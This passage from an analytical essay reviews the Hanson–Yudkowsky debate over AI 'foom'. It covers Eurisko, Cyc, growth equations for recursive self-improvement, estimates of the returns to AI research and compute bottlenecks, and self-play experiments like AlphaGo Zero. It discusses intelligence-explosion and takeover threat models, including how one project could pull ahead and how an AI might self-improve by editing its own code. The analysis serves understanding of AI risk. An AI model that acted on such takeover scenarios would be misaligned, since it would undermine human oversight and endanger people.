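Eurisko then stalled, and Lenat couldn't push it any further. Yudkowsky called it "more recursive than either humans or natural selection" (p. 155), so its failure to take off needed an explanation. He thought the program was too stupid to make good use of its freedom. It changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, without insight into why a change might work. Each improvement therefore led to less than one further improvement on average, like a reactor with too little uranium.

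Lenat himself thought the problem was a lack of knowledge, and Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko as much as Yudkowsky did should take that diagnosis seriously (p. 226). This is reasonable advice, although Lenat may have been wrong about why his program failed.

On either explanation, the ability to rewrite oneself isn't enough. Hanson had written in June, before they discussed Eurisko, that being able to change one's own methods doesn't bring the wisdom to change them well (p. 69). Yudkowsky could accept this, since he expected self-improving programs to stall until they were good enough at designing minds. Eurisko is an example of such a stall, but it provides no evidence that such a threshold exists or about what happens above it.

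One could decide between the two diagnoses by giving a program like Eurisko far more knowledge, or by giving it better ways of thinking without more knowledge. Lenat spent the rest of his career on something close to the first experiment.

### Cyc

Lenat launched Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His staff wrote down facts and rules as statements of logic, and a program combined them to draw conclusions. The examples in Lenat (1995) include the rules that people have to be awake to eat and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table isn't a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias rarely mention such things because their authors assume that every reader knows them. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it would be able to learn the rest by itself from ordinary text.

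Hanson admired Cyc but didn't predict that it would succeed. In June 2008 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that it might eventually know enough to learn from everything people had written, though this was "hardly inevitable" and unlikely to happen soon. In December he praised the size and scope of its database but thought it contained only a small fraction of common sense and gave "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI in the near future (p. 227).

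Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He pointed out that a person can train a chimpanzee to hold up three signs that together read as a statement that Paris is the capital of France, but can't explain the fact to the chimpanzee (p. 230). He thought Cyc understood even less than the chimpanzee. Hanson answered that computers already did many things nobody could train a chimpanzee to do, so failing to match a chimpanzee was no reason to give up on a program.

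By July 2011 Hanson had retreated a little from his position. He still cited Lenat's diagnosis, but he admitted that Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more, or that Lenat had collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format (p. 497). At the Jane Street debate that summer, Yudkowsky said that each passing year had further falsified the idea that Cyc was promising (p. 476).

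Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a question in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to return suitable patients and its reasoning for each choice. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who had said that Cyc might make an interesting business as a search engine (p. 229) but objected to calling it a path to general intelligence.

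The larger plan failed. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes Yuxi Liu's long history of the project, gives Cyc's final size as about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. In *Cyc*, Liu writes that there is still no evidence that the system has general intelligence. Liu also says that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop it, made matters worse. Secrecy makes Cyc harder to judge from outside, but outsiders would probably have noticed if it had learned to read and teach itself.

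Lenat didn't abandon the approach. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* reports that he hoped to combine Cyc with large language models, so that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. In 2023 he and the psychologist Gary Marcus published a paper arguing for such a combination. Lenat died on 31 August that year. On its website, Cycorp still presents itself as a machine-reasoning company and maintains that AI trained to spot correlations in large amounts of data is not enough.

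Hanson had suggested that other AI projects importing Cyc's facts would be a sign of its success, but this didn't happen either. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the most advanced systems don't need those facts. The post concedes that people can check Cyc's reasoning in a way they can't check a neural network's, and that the approach might in principle recover one day.

Lenat claimed that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and he planned to supply it by having people write it down in logic. The plan could have failed because either the claim or the method was wrong.

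There is reason to doubt that Cyc simply needed more rules. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules, and probably twice as many. Cyc's thirty million assertions are sixty times the higher figure. The counts were made years apart and may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to make a shortage of rules an unconvincing explanation.

Other researchers have accepted Lenat's claim about knowledge while questioning his method. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed wholeheartedly that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but asked how to encode and use it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, wrote that the goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc persists in the field.

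Cyc's failure is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a mind needs little content to begin with. Lenat had staff enter common sense by hand because he thought a machine couldn't learn to read without it. Language models have since picked up a good deal of common sense from ordinary human writing, so he seems to have been wrong about how a machine could acquire such knowledge, not about whether it needed any.

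## Theoretical evidence: models of self-improving growth

No earlier project had kept improving itself for long, so Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about what would follow mathematically if one did. Yudkowsky proposed a few short equations, and Hanson thought they left out most of what matters. Researchers have since developed fuller versions and tried to estimate the numbers in them. (Page numbers again refer to the ebook of Hanson and Yudkowsky.)

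### From a bond to an equation

Yudkowsky began his post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, with a bond that pays $10 a year (pp. 244–246). If the owner spends the interest, she has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total, y, depends only on the time, t, so y = f(t). If she uses each payment to buy more bonds, she also earns interest on the interest. The rate at which y grows, dy/dt, then depends on y itself, so dy/dt = f(y). The straight line y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky used this switch from f(t) to f(y) to represent what happens when an AI starts to improve itself.

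Self-improvement produces sustained growth only if the feedback continues. In a post of 5 December, Yudkowsky imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year (pp. 314–317). The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler that speeds itself up once and then gets no faster. If the friend instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the investment would grow by 4% every year.

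Yudkowsky then applied the switch to Moore's Law (pp. 317–324). Suppose the speed of computer chips grows as e^t because engineers keep improving them, and that these engineers are then replaced by emulations running on their own chips. Faster chips make the emulations think faster, so progress depends on the time they have experienced, y, rather than calendar time, t. Chip speed is then e^y, which is also the rate at which the emulations experience time, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C.

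Suppose chips take 18 months to double in speed. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 18 months of their own time but only nine calendar months. The one after that takes four and a half calendar months. However many doublings follow, the total stays under three years.

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes a version of this argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought his younger self sounded "horrifyingly naive" (p. 246). He offered the emulated engineers only as an illustration and didn't expect infinite computing in a finite time. He also pointed out that the engineers become faster but no smarter, which leaves out what he considered the interesting part. Hutter likewise distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world would notice if everything in it sped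 up equally.

Although it is only an illustration, the example helps distinguish strong feedback from weak. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, chips would double in speed every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. Emulated engineers who received chips six doublings ahead of their own would work 64 times as fast (pp. 318–324). Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree that Intel depended so little on its own products (p. 398).

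### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky concluded from equations like these that self-improvement should "either flatline or blow up" (p. 249). He called the narrow range between these outcomes the soft-takeoff keyhole.

The simple equation dy/dt = y^p provides a test. If p is 1, doubling y doubles the speed at which it grows. That speed less than doubles if p is below 1 and more than doubles if p is above 1. In the table, y starts at 1 in each case.

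| p | y at t = 4 | y at t = 5 | y at t = 10 | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 36 | 1,998 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 32 | 243 | 74 |
| 1 | 55 | 148 | 22,026 | 13.8 |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | Infinite | – | 4.7 |

Exponential growth is a knife edge here because it requires p to be exactly 1, but every value of p between 0 and 1 produces slower growth that continues indefinitely. It would be odd to call this slower growth a flatline. At p = 0.8, for example, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but y gains 16 per unit of time at t = 5 and 81 at t = 10.

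Whether p is slightly below or slightly above 1 also makes little difference over a limited rise. The curve reaches a million after 14.8 units of time at p = 0.99 and after 12.9 at p = 1.01. The second curve becomes infinite, but only at t = 100.

Growth flatlines only if it reaches a ceiling, as an optimizing compiler does after a single boost in speed (p. 248). Diminishing returns alone don't create a ceiling. Yudkowsky told Hanson that with "sublinear" returns, feedback would make growth slower than before (p. 326), but this is false in simple cases. For example, if y is the square root of t, y reaches 10 at t = 100. With feedback, if dy/dt is the square root of y and y starts at 1, y reaches about 2,600 in the same time.

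A better defense is that Yudkowsky meant the pace of growth rather than the shape of the curve. In a comment that Hanson quoted, he wrote that an AI would miss the "human timescale keyhole" (p. 298). That claim depends on how long the model's unit of time is. At p = 0.8, y grows 32-fold in five days if the unit is a day, and in fifty years if it is a decade. The equation does not set the unit, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for speed, such as his comparison of processors with neurons.

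He also doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations (p. 246), because real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls (p. 268). This objection is fair, but it also weakens his case for the keyhole, which rested partly on the same equations.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. One example is dA/dt = A log A, where A is the AI's capability. If A is 2 at t = 0, it reaches about 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, but it is finite at every later time. Whether a model predicts infinite capability by a certain date therefore depends partly on which formula its author chose.

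### What Hanson thought the equations left out

Hanson found Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive because it left out nearly all the relevant factors (pp. 354–355). Dozens of things usually change together in an economy, and many speed one another up. For example, better transport enlarges markets, which lets firms specialize, and some of those firms make better transport (p. 302). Such loops usually add up to exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model can produce infinite growth if it includes only two factors that help each other and ignores the rest. A real foom would need a loop much stronger than everything that slows it down.

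His main example of what slows growth was diminishing returns, which arise because people make the easiest improvements first (p. 301). Yudkowsky blamed much of the slowdown in human economies on poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, none of which would affect a single mind. But even a perfectly organized mind would make the easiest improvements first, so it would still face diminishing returns.

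Yudkowsky agreed that returns would diminish eventually, but he thought people had so many visible flaws that an AI could far surpass them before that happened (p. 400). He estimated that scientists could do the thinking part of their work at least a thousand times faster if they stopped following false leads, holding on to silly ideas and taking bathroom breaks. Hanson replied that you can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car (p. 401). The flaws Yudkowsky pointed to were a reason to think better minds were possible, but not that they would be easy to find.

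Hanson also compared Yudkowsky's forecast to a "hockey-stick" business plan, in which sales stay flat and then rise sharply (pp. 298–301). Yudkowsky answered that most AIs, like most companies with such plans, wouldn't take off, but that some do, as Microsoft and Google did. Hanson agreed that explosive growth sometimes happens, but he still thought a model that produces it was little evidence that it would occur.

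Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to study one omitted factor, the time it takes to test ideas. Smarter agents chose better hypotheses to test, but each test took just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. An agent's advantage over a less intelligent one also had an upper limit, however hard the problem was.

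Luuk built much of this result into the simulation. His agents can't invent a quicker test, learn several things from one experiment or work out an answer without testing it. He accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. The simulation gives a reason to doubt that an AI could invent new physical technology in a week, but it is less relevant to how fast an AI could improve its own code.

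Hanson presented his own growth model in "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", a paper he first wrote in 1998. In the model, computers get steadily cheaper and take over one job after another. At first they do only the jobs that suit them best, which makes people in other jobs more productive and raises wages. Once machines do most jobs, they compete with people directly, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. The number of machine workers rises very rapidly, and the economy grows at least ten times faster. Hanson called the paper an early and crude attempt (p. 295).

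Hanson's machine workers become cheaper and more numerous, and Yudkowsky's emulated engineers become faster, but neither group becomes smarter. Yudkowsky thought this omission mattered a great deal, because four chimpanzees don't add up to a human (p. 362).

### The arithmetic of insights

Hanson also questioned whether insights could add up to the increase a foom would require. His series of twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he dismissed as far too small (p. 355). He thought a foom would need sixty doublings, which he equated with "over twenty orders of magnitude", or factors of ten (p. 397). Sixty doublings are actually about eighteen orders of magnitude, which is still vastly more than a factor of a million.

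Yudkowsky gave a much lower figure. He thought that an AI at the critical point would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred to a million) to develop nanotechnology, and that more growth would follow (p. 400). The series of insights that Hanson dismissed would therefore take an AI to the top of that range, and seven such insights would be enough to reach the bottom.

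The estimates differ so much partly because the two men measured different things. Hanson measured an AI's total capacity to get things done, roughly its economic output. There are nearly ten billion people, so he reasoned that anything able to take over the world would have to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person. He also thought the AI would start out far less capable than one person (p. 401). Yudkowsky started counting only at the critical point and paused the count at nanotechnology. His lower figure makes a takeover plausible only if nanotechnology would give the AI most of the physical power it still lacked.

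The time needed to find all twenty insights depends on how quickly they get harder. Suppose the first takes a year and each one doubles the AI's research speed. If all are equally hard, each takes half as long as the last, and the AI finds all twenty in just under two years. If each is twice as hard as the one before, each still takes a year, and all twenty take twenty years. If each is three times as hard, they take more than 6,600 years.

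### The modern equation

Most recent models use the same comparison between the growth of research effort and the growth of difficulty. They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software and R is the amount of research effort. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is less than 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

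Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If better software halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant. This is the test equation from earlier, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

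Roughly speaking, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Hanson had asked Yudkowsky what separated a "tremendous" feedback effect from a "fractional" one (p. 328). In this equation, the dividing line is r = 1.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated an AI company that has replaced every researcher with thirty equally capable AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person. They based their range for r on past improvements in algorithms, then adjusted it by judgment, for example to allow for limited computing power.

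*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that a single r isn't enough. Models with a single r imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separated efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run, from capability, which determines what share of research tasks they can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both exceed 1. If capability stops improving, people have to do the remaining tasks, which delays the rest of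 the research, and if efficiency stops improving, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| r, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| r in three research areas, reported by Chan and colleagues | 1.2–1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency returns, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability returns, Tadepalli | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

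Every central value is above 1, but all but one of the ranges extend below it. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. The result depended most on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

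Tadepalli's reason for separating efficiency from capability is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that more minds are not the same as better ones. But the model doesn't support the idea that better minds would be enough by themselves, because efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the simulations.

These estimates also make the keyhole seem wider than Yudkowsky thought. If the return that limits progress is 1.07, Tadepalli's long-run formula implies that a millionfold increase in cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, would make growth only about 2.6 times as fast. An AI with that return could improve at a fairly steady rate for a long time.

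Steady progress could still be very fast. Davidson and Houlden estimated that if a company replaced all its researchers with AIs, its software would immediately start improving 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. Even if r were slightly below 1, progress would slow only gradually from that higher speed. They saw about a 60% chance that the company would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Thirty years of progress in one seemed out of reach without a major new approach to AI.

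Davidson and Houlden also assumed that software could improve by at most 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AIs take over the research. The lower figure matches the top of Yudkowsky's range, and the higher one is below Hanson's twenty. The comparison is loose because they measured software efficiency, not economic output. They also described their estimate of the limit as partly guesswork.

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if r stayed at the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Software efficiency would first double in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Less than two months later, the formula gives infinite efficiency, so it must stop being accurate before then.

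This calculation uses an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Most models assume that λ can't exceed 1. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 would delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months. Chan and colleagues also warn that software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, so past data may exaggerate what researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

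None of these calculations includes the time it takes to build each new AI. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At three months each, only four generations would fit in a year. If each were ten times as capable as the last, capability would increase ten-thousandfold, but over a year rather than a week. To go foom in weeks or hours, an AI would need a way to improve itself without long training runs, such as editing its own code.

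### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as time to think. If a company gains a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, the new researchers may have little to do. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing or designing their experiments better. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of thinking can compensate for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

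Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this quantity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If companies can easily substitute computing power for employees, they should have used much more of it per employee as its relative price fell.

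In the simplest version of the model, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an explosion if returns to research are high enough. In the other version, experiments must be nearly as large as the company's biggest models, so each one needs more compute as models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed group of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

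The data aren't enough to determine which of the two versions is correct. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the figures are estimates. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, and they acknowledged that the result could be badly wrong.

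Chan and colleagues called the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and AIs might get better at this. But some ideas work well only at a large scale, so a small experiment could miss them. This bottleneck illustrates Hanson's objection about omitted factors well, since adding one realistic factor to a model can turn an explosion into a stall.

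### Growth models and locality

All these equations describe a single project or a whole economy without modeling rivals, so they can't show whether one project would pull ahead. Hanson's model has the same limitation because it combines all machine workers into one labor force.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) draws conclusions about locality from what each kind of growth requires. It argues that an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also depended on making better chips and more of them would spread power across many countries and industries. A company can write its own software but would find it much harder to take over the world's chip industry. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's calculation about Engelbart, whose laboratory produced only a small part of the technology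 it used.

The equations show how a lead would change if nobody copied anyone else. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and the leader's software stays better by the same ratio. That ratio shrinks if r is below 1 and grows if r is above 1, and Ord warns that a growing ratio would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the leader's software would be about one and a half times as good as its rival's at the start, and about eleven times as good by the time progress was ten times faster.

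Copying would greatly reduce the leader's advantage. If the rival always had the software the leader had a month earlier, the advantage at that point would be about threefold. With a week's delay, the leader would be only about a third ahead.

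## Experimental evidence: varying architecture, data and compute

AI researchers can change one part of a system and measure the difference, which nobody can do with human evolution. Since 2017 they have trained systems without human examples, swapped one network design for another, and trained the same design on different text. Hardly any of them were trying to settle the debate, so their experiments don't always separate architecture from content where Hanson and Yudkowsky did.

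### Go without human games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. That version, AlphaGo Lee, had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was trained without any human games.

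AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network to rate the possible moves in a position and estimate who will win. A search guided by the network then runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move ratings come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, in a cycle that began with random moves.

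After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days. It won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. The imitator both learned from human examples and did not practise against itself, so the match with AlphaGo Master is a better test of what human knowledge adds. Master used the same kind of network and learning method as the self-taught program, but it started from human games and used some human-designed features. If the two programs had similar amounts of training,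 human knowledge did not help in the long run and may have done some harm.

The design of the network mattered too. When the researchers trained four networks on the same games, switching to a residual network, a type others had developed for recognizing images, added more than 600 points to the Elo rating. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point advantage wins about 97% of the time.

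AlphaGo Zero still started with some knowledge. Its programmers gave it the rules, a network shaped like the board, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its mirror image. It also needed an enormous amount of data, which it produced itself.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program did better after its makers discarded it all. As he understood Hanson, such knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains in AI. Hanson also seemed to expect that adapting AI to a new subject would take components from many companies, whereas AlphaGo Zero was simple and came from one laboratory. Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing them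 all, without any recursive self-improvement. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen this and had lost money betting against it.

Some of this evidence supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to. The residual network was a published idea from outside DeepMind, so the laboratory had benefited from the kind of sharing that Hanson described. Yudkowsky also mentioned that AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's specialized chips, but that was for playing a match, and training took far more. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games required more than nine years of searching, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once.

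Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve quickly at a single task. His question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool that outperforms people at one thing, like the tools computer scientists had long used to sort lists. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and he thought the details mattered more than the architecture in those combinations. One team could foom by finding a simple tool only if it was the last one needed. He had answered an earlier claim about Go programs similarly in *How Different AGI Software*, writing that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference but that most value comes from many small ones.

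Hanson was right that skill at Go is little evidence of broad ability. His "pure fantasy" remark in 2008 was about human-level intelligence, which AlphaGo Zero didn't have. Still, his reply means that only broad systems can test his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said his view might change if he saw examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improve a system's performance.

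In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested that much the same argument applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple standard design and a lot of computing power to beat more specialized programs. These models are broader than a Go program, but they learned from human writing, so they can't show that an AI could do without it.

### StarCraft and Dota

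In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn used two video games to argue that AlphaGo Zero might be a special case. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions per match. 1a3orn wrote that neither DeepMind's StarCraft program nor OpenAI's Dota program could train without starting from human data. This is true of the StarCraft program, but the Dota program could train without human data.

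DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days against many versions of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from the way people play, and ended up ranked above 99.8% of players.

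In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that removing all the human data reduced the program's rating from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 scored by the easiest opponent built into the game. They explained that a player that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps that would make them useful. But this experiment used one map and limited training, so self-play might still have worked with much more practice or a better way of exploring.

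OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 by playing against itself, without using recorded human games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, though it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

People supplied knowledge in another form, by writing rules for which items OpenAI Five should buy and in what order. They also used their knowledge of the game to choose extra rewards, for things like collecting resources, and these were important for the program's success. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five followed a fixed rule where AlphaStar used statistics from human games to help make similar decisions.

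1a3orn's broader point still holds after the correction, since both programs inherited something from people. But OpenAI Five inherited a list of rewards and some shopping rules, which is very little compared with the other program's large collection of recorded games. Yudkowsky had expected "a small pool of programmer-teachers" to be enough to get an AI started (pp. 402–403), and OpenAI Five fits that description fairly well. Its designers thought it would eventually have played better without their scripts.

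Learning Go took so little human help partly because the games are relatively short. There is always a winner after about 150 moves, so even a program that is just starting to learn can learn something from random play. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, and it is very hard to tell from a win or loss which of them were good.

### Learning to reason

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar experiment with reasoning. It took a language model already trained on trillions of words and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. This further training rewarded correct answers but provided no worked solutions. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from about 16% to 71%. It also started to write longer chains of reasoning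 and check its own work.

In *Absolute Zero*, published in May 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues also removed the human-written problems that earlier work had still used. Their model made up small programming puzzles, tried to solve them, and ran the code to check its answers. On tests of programming and mathematics, it did better overall than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples selected by people.

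Despite their names, neither system started from zero. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this kind of training began to work largely because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A model that solves 16% of its problems will get two or three right in sixteen attempts, and training can then strengthen whatever led to those answers. A network with random settings would pick words at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, its chance of producing even a correct ten-word answer would be one in 10⁵⁰.

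These experiments show that a model trained on a large amount of text doesn't need people to demonstrate reasoning. They provide almost no evidence about what it could have learned without that text. Hanson could argue that the model had already inherited human knowledge from the text, while Yudkowsky could argue that an AI needs very little further help once it has learned enough to get started.

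### Design, data and scale

Training a language model to a given standard takes much less computing power than it used to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long this requirement takes to halve, all between six and eight months. Researchers agree much less about what caused the decline.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To examine the role of model design, they trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older type of network, although multiplying their separate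 effects would have predicted 21.7 times.

The large gains appeared only when the researchers also varied the scale. The older network, an LSTM, reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023, and projected that switching from an LSTM to a transformer would increase efficiency by a factor of 352 at that scale. A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6.

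Multiplied together, these factors make training about 3,360 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, the better balance for 16% and the remaining changes for 12%.

The 72% is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would become large when extended to 2023. The 22,000 the researchers wanted to explain is also 6.5 times the total they found. If the missing part came entirely from other sources, the transformer's share would fall to 59%. One possible source is better training text, which they didn't vary.

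In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

| Experiment | Period | Efficiency gain from design | Efficiency gain from training text | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
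| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 352 times from the transformer, 2.6 times from smaller changes | Not varied | Small models, extended to about 10²² operations |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 3.7 times | 12 times | Up to 10¹⁹ operations |

The two results are compatible. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their figures leave out the biggest design change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Multiplying Patel and Han's figures for design and text gives a factor of 44, but using the newest recipe and the newest text together produced a gain of only about 15.

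They also warned that better text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and small experiments can't measure that benefit.

The twelvefold gain measures how much it helps to collect and select human writing better. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later collections drew on far more of the web and used better methods to pick out useful pages, such as a program that predicts which text will improve a model. All the collections contained human writing, so the gain does not measure the value of human content or show how well a model would do without it.

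Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few design changes that help more at larger scales. It also notes that some estimates could change nearly tenfold under different assumptions.

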